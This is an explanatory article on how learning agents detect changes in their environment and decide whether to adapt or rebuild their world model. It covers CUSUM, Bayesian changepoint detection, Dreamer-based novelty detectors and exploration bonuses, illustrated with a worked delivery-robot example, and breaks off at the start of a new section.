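# When the environment changes: adapting a learned world model or building a new one

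## What is a world model, and what can change in an environment?

A world model is an agent's learned predictor of what its environment will do next, given the agent's action. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or software that handles invoices. It can use the world model to simulate an action before taking it. According to an explainer in Mint, the idea goes back at least to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test hypotheses on it. The machine-learning survey *World Models* (2026) similarly defines a world model as a learned representation of how an environment behaves, one that supports prediction, simulation and decisions.

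But environments change. Motors wear, roads close, and companies rewrite their refund rules. The model still predicts the environment it learned from, so plans that rely on it start to fail. Correcting the old model keeps the parts that are still true, but building a new one gets rid of everything outdated. Which option takes less work depends on what has changed and by how much.

### A robot on a slippery floor

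Most of this research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards (Padakandla, 2020, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*). For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels down a tiled corridor 20 squares long. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are the directions it can move in. The dynamics are the rules for how the state changes after an action. On these tiles, the wheels grip on 90% of attempted moves and the robot advances one square. On the other 10%, they slip and it stays where it is. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action. Here it is −1 for each attempted move, so quicker deliveries score higher. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

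Then someone changes the floor polish. The wheels now slip on 30% of moves, and nobody tells the robot. The moment of such an abrupt change is called a changepoint.

At a 10% slip rate, the robot needs an average of 20/0.9, or about 22.2, moves to get down the corridor. At 30%, it needs 20/0.7, or about 28.6. Suppose the building also has a carpeted detour of 26 squares on which the wheels never slip. This detour is slower than the tiles at the old slip rate but faster at the new one. A robot that still plans with the old rate keeps choosing the tiles and wastes an average of about 2.6 moves per delivery.

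Some agents have no world model. Padakandla separates model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, from model-free ones, which learn directly how good each action or policy is. A model-free robot would need many slow trips to learn that the tiles had become a bad choice. A robot with a model only has to estimate the new slip rate, and can then work out the better route without driving it.

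### Tables, neural networks and programs

The simplest world model is a table that holds the probability of each next square for every square and action. The robot fills it in by counting. It slipped on 100 of its 1,000 moves on the tiles, so it enters 0.9 for reaching the next square and 0.1 for staying on the same one. The prediction error is the difference between what the model predicted and what the robot then observed, and an agent can also use it to detect a change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) uses "planning" for any computation of good behaviour from a known or estimated model, which includes comparing the two routes above.

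An agent can also use its model to practice, by running imaginary deliveries through the table and learning from them as if they had happened. Richard Sutton introduced this in 1991 with a system called Dyna, according to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024). In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used neural networks instead of tables to simulate simple visual environments.

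Tables fail once the robot sees through a camera, because hardly any two images match pixel for pixel and each would need its own row. The best-known solution is Dreamer. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran its third version on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. A network called the encoder compresses each image into a short code. A second network, with a memory, takes in the codes and actions so far, and Dreamer uses this memory to predict the next code before the next image arrives. Other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. Another reconstructs the image from the code and the memory, which forces the code to keep the information that matters.

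Dreamer then trains its policy, the "actor", inside this model on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, while a "critic" estimates the reward after each sequence ends. In the real environment, the actor picks actions directly, with no lookahead. After a change, Dreamer must therefore learn better predictions and then retrain the actor, whereas a planner that works from a table behaves differently as soon as someone corrects the table.

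Dreamer keeps training on a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. When Yang (2026) changed the physics of a simulated walking robot in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, the Dreamer agent's buffer held about 150,000 steps, all recorded under the old physics.

A world model can also be text or code. In WorldCoder, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes Python functions for the transitions and rewards, and the agent plans by running the program, without calling the language model again. Alternatively, the language model can itself predict in writing what will happen next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches because a person can inspect and replay a program but not a prediction that comes directly from the network.

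For the delivery robot, the code might contain the line `slip = 0.1`, and only that number would need to change after the new polish. Dreamer stores the same fact across the weights of a neural network. But code has limits, and *Tycho* (2026), a system that writes Python world models for the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, leaves rich continuous motion to neural models. It relies on observations that are grids of discrete cells, which show exactly where a prediction is wrong.

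### What changes, where, how fast, and for how long

Khetarpal and colleagues describe the general problem as a decision process in which every component may depend on time. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, make a similar list and examine how each item makes old experience unreliable. Four of these items matter most for a world model.

| What changes | For the robot | What becomes of its old records |
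|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | New polish makes the tiles slippery | They show the wrong outcomes for moves on the tiles |
| Reward | The office now wants quiet deliveries, not fast ones | The outcomes are still right, the scores are wrong |
| Observations | A technician fits a different camera | The robot moves as before, but the same square looks different |
| Available actions | A repair swaps two motor cables, so "left" turns it right | "Left" in the records means another manoeuvre |

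Khetarpal and colleagues found that most work studied changes in the dynamics, the reward or both, and that much less studied changes in observations or actions. They knew of no method that could handle everything changing at once. Most of the experiments below concern changes in the dynamics.

Changes also differ in how much of the environment they affect. Yang doubled gravity, which alters nearly every movement of a walking body. *EvoBelief* (2026) makes a much narrower change in a small grid world with a locked door and three keys. The blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, while the walls and the way the agent moves stay the same. A model with separable parts suits a large but local change like this. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), the parts are individual business rules. The agent can check each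 rule against the software it describes, and can keep the others when one changes.

Changes also differ in speed. In an abrupt change, the rules stay fixed for a while, switch, and then stay fixed again. In drift, they change gradually. For example, as the polish wears, the slip rate climbs by one percentage point a week until it reaches 30%. Khetarpal and colleagues define the difference precisely. Under drift, the gap between the rules at two moments is smaller than some constant times the time between them, so yesterday's model is never far off. Abrupt changes have no such bound. Papers use the word "drift" differently, though, and *EvoBelief* applies it to its key switch, which happens between episodes.

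Old conditions may also return, for example if the cleaners use one polish in winter and another in summer. A context is a set of conditions, possibly recurring, under which the environment's rules stay the same. Padakandla uses the word for the transition probabilities and rewards in force at a given time. (Run and Ding instead use it for the history that an agent with fixed weights reads before it acts.) If a context returns, winter records that did harm in July become useful again in December, and an agent that discarded them has to relearn the winter floor. *ε-WM* (2026) tests most of these possibilities on two robot arms and a simulated hopping robot. It uses equal numbers of sequences with no lasting change, one lasting change, repeated switches to new values, alternation between two settings, a return to normal, and slow drift.

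The difficulty of the problem also depends on whether the agent caused the change and how much it is told about it. Heavy traffic from the robot itself could wear the polish away, but Khetarpal and colleagues report that in the clear majority of experiments the environment changes regardless of what the agent does. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit for testing agents with different amounts of information about a change. One of its environments is very similar to the robot's corridor. It is a frozen lake that becomes more slippery, which changes the chance of moving in the intended direction. The agent can be given no notice, like the delivery robot, or it can be told that something has changed, told by how much, or given an up-to-date model.

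The size of a change can also be measured. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) scores changes to the same lake from 0, for no change, to 1.333, for a surface where the agent, which used to always move in the intended direction, now moves in that direction or to either side with probability 1/3 each. The top score equals the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. The same sum for the delivery robot, whose probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.4.

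### New rules or merely new places

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent learned in and those it now acts in. Statisticians distinguish two kinds, which call for different treatment. The first is covariate shift. Suppose the robot starts delivering to the basement, where it has never been but the tiles and polish are the same. It may predict badly there, but only because it lacks data. Its upstairs records are still accurate, so it should explore and add to them. The second is concept shift, which is what happens with the new polish. The robot's old records of the tiles are no longer accurate, and a model fitted to old and new records together will predict a slip rate between 10% and 30%, which is wrong for both the old polish and the new.

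Success in one case is weak evidence of success in the other. An agent can handle unfamiliar buildings well and still fail when a familiar one changes halfway through a delivery. Run and Ding do not accept good results on new tasks as proof that an agent can adapt.

The line between the two depends partly on what the agent can observe. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that an environment with changing dynamics or rewards can always be rewritten as a fixed environment with a variable the agent cannot see. If the robot had a sensor for polish, whether the floor was polished would be part of its state. A robot that had learned about both kinds of floor would then not need to repair its model, because the rules covering both floors would have stayed the same.

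### The possible responses, and how to score them

After the change, the robot can keep its model despite the extra slips. It can adapt the model by correcting all or part of it with new experience. It can discard some of what it has stored, such as the records from before the changepoint, or the slip rate but not the map of the building. If it stored a model last winter, when the floor was just as slippery, it can switch to that one. Or it can restart, which means discarding the existing model, including the map, and learning a new one from new experience. These options overlap in real systems. One of the agents in Yang's experiment does a partial restart, resetting the part of Dreamer that predicts what happens next but keeping the encoder and the policy.

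These responses can rank differently depending on whether we measure how fast the agent recovers or how well it performs in the end. In Yang's test with doubled gravity, an agent that kept training on all its data averaged 268 points per episode in the first 30,000 frames after the change, while the agent with the reset predictor averaged 171. Over the next 60,000 frames the order reversed, with the first agent averaging 256 and the second 441. These averages come from three runs of one walking task, and the experimenter timed the reset, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

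*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls the two measures adaptive efficiency (the number of interactions until performance settles) and asymptotic adaptive performance (the level at which it settles). An agent can do poorly on both. In *NovGrid* (2022), another grid world, a standard model-free agent needed about 300,000 steps to settle after a different key began to open the door, and its reward settled at 0.8, lower than before the change.

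Run and Ding define recovery time as how long average performance takes to reach a chosen fraction of the best possible. Depending on the fraction, a robot can count as recovered without having learned anything. After the change, the robot that never leaves the tiles makes 91% as many deliveries per hour as the best possible (26 moves against 28.6), so a 90% threshold counts it as recovered from the first minute.

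Regret avoids the threshold. It is the reward an agent loses compared with one that always acts best for the current environment. Padakandla writes it, for a run of $T$ steps from a starting state $s_0$, as

$$\text{Regret} = V_T^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $V_T^*(s_0)$ is the total reward the best policy can expect and the sum is what the agent actually collected. The words "for the current environment" carry much of the weight in this definition. Suppose the robot makes half of its deliveries before the change and half after. The tiles then cost 25.4 moves on average over the whole period and the carpet costs 26, so the best single route is the tiles, and a robot that never adapts has no regret at all by that standard. Compare it with an agent that changes route when the floor changes, as Run and Ding recommend under the name dynamic regret, and it loses 2.6 moves on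 every delivery after the changepoint.

Regret also depends on how long the new conditions last. Suppose the robot restarts and makes 150 extra moves relearning the building before it settles on using the carpet. A robot that kept its old model would have lower total regret for the first 58 deliveries after the change and higher total regret from the 59th. If the cleaners go back to the old polish within the month, restarting may have caused more regret than keeping the old model.

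## How can an agent tell that its environment has changed?

When the delivery robot's wheels slip, the cleaners may have changed the floor polish, but the wheels also slipped on one move in ten with the old polish. Three slips in a row are stronger evidence of a change, though such a run happens by chance on the old floor about once every 1,100 moves, or once in 50 deliveries. A robot that rebuilt its model after every such run would keep discarding a correct model.

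The robot therefore has to distinguish a change in the rules from the noise that its model already predicts. Gary Lorden, a statistician who did much of the early mathematics on this problem, and Keith Devlin describe the task in a popular book as "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations" (quoted in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

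A single prediction error cannot show whether the environment has changed. The robot's model gives a slip a probability of 0.1, so every slip is a fairly large error, and it is as large after the change of polish as before. Only the frequency of large errors changes. Shewhart charts, among the earliest detectors in industrial quality control, test each observation by itself and so lose the information in past observations, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. Such a chart would not help the robot, because a move has only two outcomes. The chart could either sound an alarm at every slip, which means a false alarm every ten moves on average, or never sound one.

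### Adding up the evidence

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score instead. His method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". After each move, the robot compares how probable the outcome was under the new slip rate and under the old one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr), \qquad \ell(x) = \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

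Here $x_n$ is the outcome of move $n$, $f_0$ gives its probability before the change, and $f_1$ gives its probability after. A slip adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to the score, and a clean move adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

On the old floor, ten moves contain one slip and nine clean moves on average. Together they lower the score by 1.16, so it keeps returning to zero. On the new floor, ten moves contain three slips and seven clean moves on average, which together raise the score by 1.54. The rule that the score never falls below zero prevents a long delay in detecting the change. Without it, 1,000 moves on the old floor would take the score to about −116, and the robot would then need about 760 moves on the new floor to get back to zero.

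Lowering the threshold shortens the delay before a change is detected but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th sample, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 samples after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it had already caused a false alarm at sample 112.

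For the robot, a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.91, limits false alarms to an average of at most one per 1,000 moves. Seven slips in a row would reach the threshold. More typically, the robot reaches it after 13 or 14 slips scattered over about 45 moves, or less than two deliveries.

### How fast detection can be

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple detection rules that become optimal as false alarms become very rare. His criterion was severe. He measured the average delay for the worst possible changepoint and the worst possible run of observations before it. For the robot, the worst case is a polish change at a moment when the score happens to be zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes as close as any rule can to the shortest possible delay in this limit, and, according to Xie and colleagues, later work proved a slightly modified version exactly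 optimal. The delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}, \qquad D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms. The quantity $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It is also the average amount that each observation adds to the sum after the change. For the robot, it is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154.

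*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point at which a language model's text starts to go wrong, explains the formula in terms of collecting evidence. Evidence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. To keep false alarms down to one per 1,000 observations, the detector must collect 6.91 nats before raising an alarm. The signals in that work provide about 3.5 nats per word fragment, compared with 0.154 nats per move for the robot.

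The formula gives these delays, in moves, for different changes in the slip rate:

| Change in slip rate | Evidence per move (nats) | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 moves | Delay at one per 1,000,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 156 | 311 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.0021 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.116 | 59 | 119 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay in detecting a change. The longer delay is worth accepting if an alarm makes the robot discard its map.

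The figure of 3,300 moves is too high, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. A detector that gives a false alarm every 1,000 moves will go off sooner than that once slips become more common, so the real delay must be under 1,000 moves. But the robot could hardly distinguish that alarm from a false one. The last column does not have this problem. The robot needs thousands of moves to be confident that the slip rate has risen from 10% to 12%.

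Changes that are hard to detect tend to make little difference to the plan. At a slip rate of 12%, the tiles take 22.7 moves and the carpeted detour takes 26, so the robot should stay on the tiles whether or not it detects the change. The detour is better only when more than 23% of moves slip. Rare events that do serious harm are an exception. Suppose the robot falls down the stairs on one move in 1,000, and a change triples that rate. A detector that raises one false alarm per million moves would take about 10,600 moves to detect the change, and the robot would fall about 32 times before then.

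CUSUM's performance also depends on the change it is set up to detect. The score for detecting a 30% slip rate rises, on average, only when the true rate is above 18.6%. If the polish wears gradually and the slip rate climbs from 10% by one percentage point a week, the score will tend to keep falling back to zero until the ninth week. This score also can't detect the floor becoming less slippery, because clean moves only push it towards zero. To detect that, the robot needs a second score with the two rates swapped. Engineers can run several scores side by side, but this produces more false alarms. An experiment on forgetting and restarting, described later, also uses CUSUM as its detector.

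### When the new rules are unknown

The robot will rarely know the new slip rate in advance. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that estimates the new rate while it looks for the change. The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. The robot cannot observe the run length, so it keeps a probability for every possible value, such as 40 moves or 1,000. For each value, it also keeps a separate estimate of the slip rate, using only the moves in that run.

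The method also needs an assumed rate of change, known as the hazard $H$. In the simplest version, this is a constant. A hazard of 1/1,000 means that the rules have a one in 1,000 chance of changing at any move, however long they have lasted. After each move, the robot then updates its probabilities in four steps:

1. For each run length, it looks up the probability $\pi$ that this run's own estimate gave to what just happened.
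2. It multiplies the probability of that run length by $\pi$ and by $1-H$, and assigns the result to a run that is one move longer.
3. It also multiplies the probability of each run length by $\pi$ and by $H$, adds up the results, and assigns the total to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one, and adds the new move to the records of each run.

For example, suppose the robot has recorded 100 slips in 1,000 moves when the polish changes, and 12 of the next 40 moves are slips. It treats every slip rate as equally likely at the start of a new run. This exact sequence of moves is then about 59 times more probable if a new run began 40 moves ago than if the old run is still going. But with a hazard of 1/1,000, the odds against a change at that particular move were 999 to 1. The old run is therefore still ahead, by 17 to 1. After 80 moves with 24 slips,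 the sequence is about 7,700 times more probable under the new run, which now leads by nearly 8 to 1. (The full method also considers changes a few moves earlier or later, so the robot would become confident of *some* recent change a little sooner.)

This is slower than the 45 moves for CUSUM, largely because CUSUM had the 30% slip rate from the start. The assumed hazard also matters. If the robot expected a change every 50 moves, the new run would already be slightly more probable than the old one after 40 moves, but the robot would also infer many changes that never happened. Padakandla's general definition of the problem covers everything from rules that change at every step to rules that never change, and choosing a hazard means assuming a rate of change somewhere between the two. Adams and MacKay set the hazard by hand, using 1/250 for oil-well readings and daily stock returns, and 1/1,000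 for weekly counts of mining disasters.

Unlike CUSUM, the method does not need an alarm, because the robot can predict the next move by averaging over all the run lengths. With only the two runs in the example, it would predict a slip rate of 12% after 40 moves and 28% after 80. The carpet becomes the better route at 23%, so by move 80 the robot would have changed course without declaring a changepoint.

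Adams and MacKay present their evidence in the 2007 paper as plots. In the well data, for instance, the most probable run length drops to zero where the readings jump. They did not measure false alarms or detection delays. Each observation adds another possible run length, so the computation keeps growing, but dropping the very improbable run lengths keeps it manageable.

More important for the choice between adapting and restarting, the method assumes that the rules after a changepoint are unrelated to the rules before it, so the agent starts learning from scratch with each new run. That is reasonable for a slip rate, which the robot can relearn in a few deliveries, but it would be wasteful for a map of the whole building, most of which the cleaners have not changed.

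### Error signals in neural world models

Dreamer can compare the code it predicted for each image with the code it computes once the image arrives. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) used this comparison to build a change detector for DreamerV2. They wanted to avoid a hand-tuned threshold, because choosing one requires some idea of what changes to expect.

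Their detector has the network compute the code in four ways: from its memory and the image together, from the memory alone, from the image alone, and from neither. It then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ to measure how far each of the other three is from the code that uses both. The situation counts as normal as long as

$$D(\text{both} \,\|\, \text{memory}) \;\le\; D(\text{both} \,\|\, \text{neither}) - D(\text{both} \,\|\, \text{image}).$$

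The left side is the prediction error, or how much the image changes what the network expected from memory. The right side is a threshold that the network recalculates at every step. It measures how much closer the image alone gets to the full code than no information does. In a familiar environment, the left side is small and the right side is large. After a change, the left side can rise sharply while the right side shrinks. If the image alone is further from the full code than no information is, the right side becomes negative. The alarm is then certain, because the left side is a divergence and can't be below zero.

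Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, then ran them for 300 episodes in each altered version without further learning. They compared their detector with two others, whose settings they tuned for each environment. One measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted and observed images. The other, RIQN, uses five networks to predict each feature of the next observation and runs CUSUM on the errors. The table gives, for some of their tests, the average number of steps from when the change first became observable to the alarm.

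| Change | Their detector | Pixel comparison | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible (*Freeway*) | under 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Gravity changes (*Seaquest*) | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Walking robot has less friction | 17.3 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Four-legged robot has more damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The new detector caught the invisible cars immediately, but it took much longer to catch these changes in physics, and the tuned pixel comparison was faster on them. For the four-legged robot, the detector's error scores were almost the same before and after the change. These changes in physics are most like the new floor polish, because the world looks the same but moves differently.

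The new detector had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every environment, while RIQN averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the simulated robots. These false alarms explain some of the other results. In a pole-balancing task, RIQN detected small disturbances after 6 steps and the new detector took 52. But RIQN's false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that goes off most of the time is likely to go off soon after a change by chance. Even a 1% rate may be too high for some purposes, because if it applies to single steps, it allows an average of one false alarm every 100 steps.

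The new detector also judges each step separately, as a Shewhart chart does. This is sensible if an alarm only stops the robot until an engineer arrives, since stopping early is safe. If an alarm makes the robot discard its model, one strange camera image should not be enough to trigger it, and a CUSUM score on the same errors would be safer.

### An agent that is still learning

Detecting change this way assumes that the model was good before the change. Early in training, its prediction errors are large everywhere. When Zollicoffer and colleagues tracked their detector during training in a grid world, it flagged everything as new at first and stopped only as the model learned to predict.

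A trained agent can have the same trouble in places it has rarely visited. In one grid world, the agent always started on the left and walked through a door to a goal on the right, so it never had a reason to see the door from behind. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the detector mistook the back of the door for a change in the environment. In an experiment where the goal stopped working, the detector was right about which steps involved the change only 49% of the time. Training the agent from both sides of the map beforehand raised accuracy to 91%. The delivery robot would have the same problem in the basement, where its errors would look like those caused by new polish.

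Because a model's errors generally decline during training, an agent can use a moving baseline, comparing each error with its recent errors rather than with a fixed limit. Large errors then count as normal early in training, and the limit tightens as the model improves. This method also allows for inherently noisy environments.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses such a baseline with DreamerV3. At each step, the model predicts the next 15 steps, and the system later averages the differences between these predictions and what happened, separately for the observations and the reward. If either error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling average, the system flags a change and starts to retrain the model and the policy on new data only.

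They tested this on three robots. In a simulated walking figure, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint. In a simulated four-legged robot, they cut the speed of one hind leg's motors to a third. They also moved a model car from a simulation to a real track and later put socks on its rear wheels. The system detected each robot's first change and began to retrain. Over ten runs, the walking figure largely recovered in under 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. The real car needed about 40,000 steps to regain the rewards it had earned in simulation.

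In these experiments, the socks are the change most like a change of floor polish, and they almost went undetected. The car began to spin in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. The error rose sharply in one variable, the speed at which the car turns, but averaging it with the others hid most of the rise. A separate score for each variable would have shown the rise more clearly, although each extra score is another source of false alarms.

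Domberg and Schildbach report neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay, so their results do not show how well the three-standard-deviation rule balances the two. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about one step in 370 would cross the limit by chance, which at the car's 20 steps per second means a false alarm every 19 seconds on average. They also started with fully trained models, so they did not test whether the moving baseline works for an agent that is still learning.

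A moving baseline can miss a slow change because the baseline shifts along with it. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 moves a week and its slip rate climbs by one percentage point a week. In the first week, it slips about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Each week after that, it slips about ten more times than the week before, an increase of roughly one standard deviation. If the robot compares each week only with the previous one, its slip rate could reach 30% without triggering an alarm. If it keeps comparing with the first week instead, the difference would reach three standard deviations after three more weeks. It makes sense to keep both a recent baseline to detect abrupt changes and an old one to detect drift.

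### Changes that produce no error

An agent can also watch its reward, which is simpler than comparing images and is the obvious signal for an agent without a world model. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces and Reward Functions* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes MORPHIN, a model-free system that adds up the differences between each episode's reward and the running average. When the sum passes a threshold, MORPHIN goes back to exploring at the maximum rate but keeps what it has learned.

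In a simulation of traffic lights, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic and recovered quickly. When the traffic later became lighter, it did not detect the change, because the new rewards fell within the range it had seen before and the sum never reached the threshold. This did little harm, since the agent's performance improved anyway. Zollicoffer and colleagues raise a more serious objection to watching the reward, which is that by the time it drops, the agent may already have done something it cannot undo. But there is still reason to watch the reward as well as the observation error, because in the example of the car with socks, the reward revealed a change that the average observation error hid.

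MORPHIN's experience did include the lighter traffic, so a more sensitive test could have detected the change. Other changes leave no trace in the agent's experience. Richard Sutton demonstrated this by testing Dyna, his system that learns a model and practices in it, in two mazes. In one maze, a barrier blocks the agent's usual path and a longer path opens elsewhere. The agent runs into the barrier, its prediction fails, and it eventually finds the longer path. In the other maze, the usual path stays open and a shortcut appears. The ordinary Dyna agent keeps using the old path, where every prediction remains correct. It occasionally tries a random action, but it would need many of them in the right order to reach the shortcut.

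The delivery robot has the same problem after it switches to the carpet. Suppose the cleaners go back to the old polish. The tiles are now the faster route again, at 22.2 moves against 26, but the robot no longer drives on them. It gets no prediction errors from the tiles, so their CUSUM score doesn't change and its model keeps the slip rate at 30%. The robot would miss the change at any threshold, and it could take 3.8 extra moves on every delivery for as long as it works in the building.

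Sutton's solution, Dyna-Q+, makes neglected actions more attractive the longer the agent has left them alone. When the agent practices in its model, it replaces the reward $r$ for an action with

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps since it last tried that action in the real environment, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. The bonus exists only in the agent's planning. It eventually grows large enough for the agent to go and look, and the agent then either finds a change or resets the count to zero. With this addition, Dyna found the shortcut.

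Choosing $\kappa$ is difficult. At $\kappa = 0.001$, the delivery robot would use the carpet for about 9,000 moves, or some 340 deliveries, before the bonus made the tiles look better. At $\kappa = 0.01$, it would try them after about seven deliveries. If the tiles are still slippery, each trial wastes about 2.6 moves. With the larger $\kappa$, the robot therefore loses an average of about 0.4 moves per delivery, but it avoids missing an improvement that would save 3.8.

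One visit is enough to tell whether a passage in Sutton's mazes is open or closed, but one trial is not enough on a floor where slips are random. To keep false alarms to one per 1,000 moves, the robot needs 6.9 nats of evidence. Each trip over the tiles with the old polish provides only about 2.6, so the robot has to make about three trips. The robot with the smaller bonus could take 1,000 deliveries to make them.

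The bonus also applies to everything the agent has neglected, whether or not it is likely to have changed. The robot will go back to check dead ends and the door of a broom cupboard, which can take a lot of time in a large building. Some of these visits may be dangerous, since the bonus will eventually give the robot a reason to return to the top of the stairs even if it once learned to keep away. The calculation also needs a count for each action in each state. These counts are easy to keep in a table, but not for a robot with a camera, because it hardly ever sees the same image twice.

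## When does old experience help, and when is it better to restart?

Suppose the delivery robot knows for certain that the cleaners changed the polish overnight, but doesn't know how slippery the new floor is. It has a good estimate of the old slip rate from 1,000 moves, but that rate no longer applies, and it has no data from the new floor. It can keep the old estimate, start again from zero, or combine the old estimate with new data. The comparison below applies textbook statistics to this invented robot, so its numbers illustrate the trade-off and don't come from a published experiment.

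### What an old estimate is worth

The old estimate is wrong by the size of the change, $d$, however long the robot goes on using it, so its squared error is $d^2$. A fresh estimate from $n$ moves on the new floor is right on average but scatters around the true rate. Its expected squared error is $s^2/n$, where $s^2 = p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the new slip rate. The fresh estimate is therefore the better one as soon as

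$$n > \frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

If the slip rate rises from 10% to 30%, the variance of a single observation, $s^2$, is 0.21, and the squared change in the rate, $d^2$, is 0.04. The ratio $s^2/d^2$ is 5.25, so the fresh estimate is more accurate on average from the sixth move after the change. If the rate rises only to 12%, the ratio is 264, so the fresh estimate needs 265 moves to become more accurate.

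At the sixth move, the fresh estimate is better than the old one but still poor. Its typical error is 19 percentage points, against 20 for the old one, and there is a 12% chance that the robot hasn't slipped at all yet. The typical error falls to five points only after 84 moves, or about three deliveries.

But the robot doesn't have to choose one estimate or the other. It can average them, and the average with the smallest expected error counts the old estimate as if it were $k = s^2/d^2$ moves on the new floor:

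$$\text{estimate} = \frac{k \times \text{old} + n \times \text{fresh}}{k + n}, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = \frac{s^2}{n + k}.$$

That is the error of a fresh estimate from $n + k$ moves, so the old estimate is worth $k$ moves of new experience. $k$ is about five if the slip rate has tripled and 264 if it has barely changed. Since $k$ is always positive, the weighted average beats a restart after any number of moves, though its advantage shrinks as new data come in. Restarting can therefore beat adapting only if the agent doesn't know how large the change was or can't give its old knowledge less weight.

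A robot that keeps adding to the same slip count after the floor changes gives each old move the same weight as a new one. If it has recorded 1,000 moves on the old floor, it needs about 1,900 on the new one before its estimated slip rate passes 23%, the point at which the carpeted detour becomes the better route. By then it has made 66 deliveries over the tiles and wasted about 170 moves. A robot that discarded its count when the floor changed would have a better estimate from the sixth move onwards.

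The next table compares these break-even points with the detection delays for the same changes, at one false alarm per 1,000 moves.

| Change in slip rate | What the old estimate is worth, in new moves | Moves needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 5.25 | 45 |
| 10% to 20% | 16 | 156 |
| 10% to 12% | 264 | 3,300 |
| 30% to 10% | 2.25 | 59 |

In every row, the old estimate starts doing more harm than good long before the robot can confirm that anything has changed. (The figure of 3,300 is too high, as noted earlier, but a stricter limit on false alarms would widen the gap.) The two columns move together because, for small changes, each move provides about $d^2/2s^2$ nats of evidence. This makes the detection delay roughly $2 \ln \gamma$ times the break-even point, where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 moves, the delay is about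 14 times the break-even point.

The robot should not discard its slip count at the slightest suspicion that the floor has changed. If the floor is the same, the robot loses an estimate that took 1,000 moves to build and needs 1,000 more to replace. Suppose it restarted after every delivery and judged the tiles by the last trip alone. On the old floor, about one trip in 85 takes more than 26 moves. After such a trip, the robot would switch to the carpet and stay there, because it would get no more data from the tiles.

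The robot also has to do the calculation separately for each thing it knows. Suppose the building has 100 stretches of floor, each with its own slip rate of 10%, and a spill raises one of them to 30%. If the robot resets only the estimate for that stretch, the fresh estimate has a lower squared error than the old one after six moves there. If it resets all 100, the total squared error of its fresh estimates falls below that of its old ones only after 228 moves on every stretch, or 22,800 moves altogether. For the 99 stretches that haven't changed, $d$ is zero, so no amount of new data can improve on the old estimate. A full restart makes sense when nearly everything has changed, or when the agent can't tell which part has.

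### How far back to remember when the change never stops

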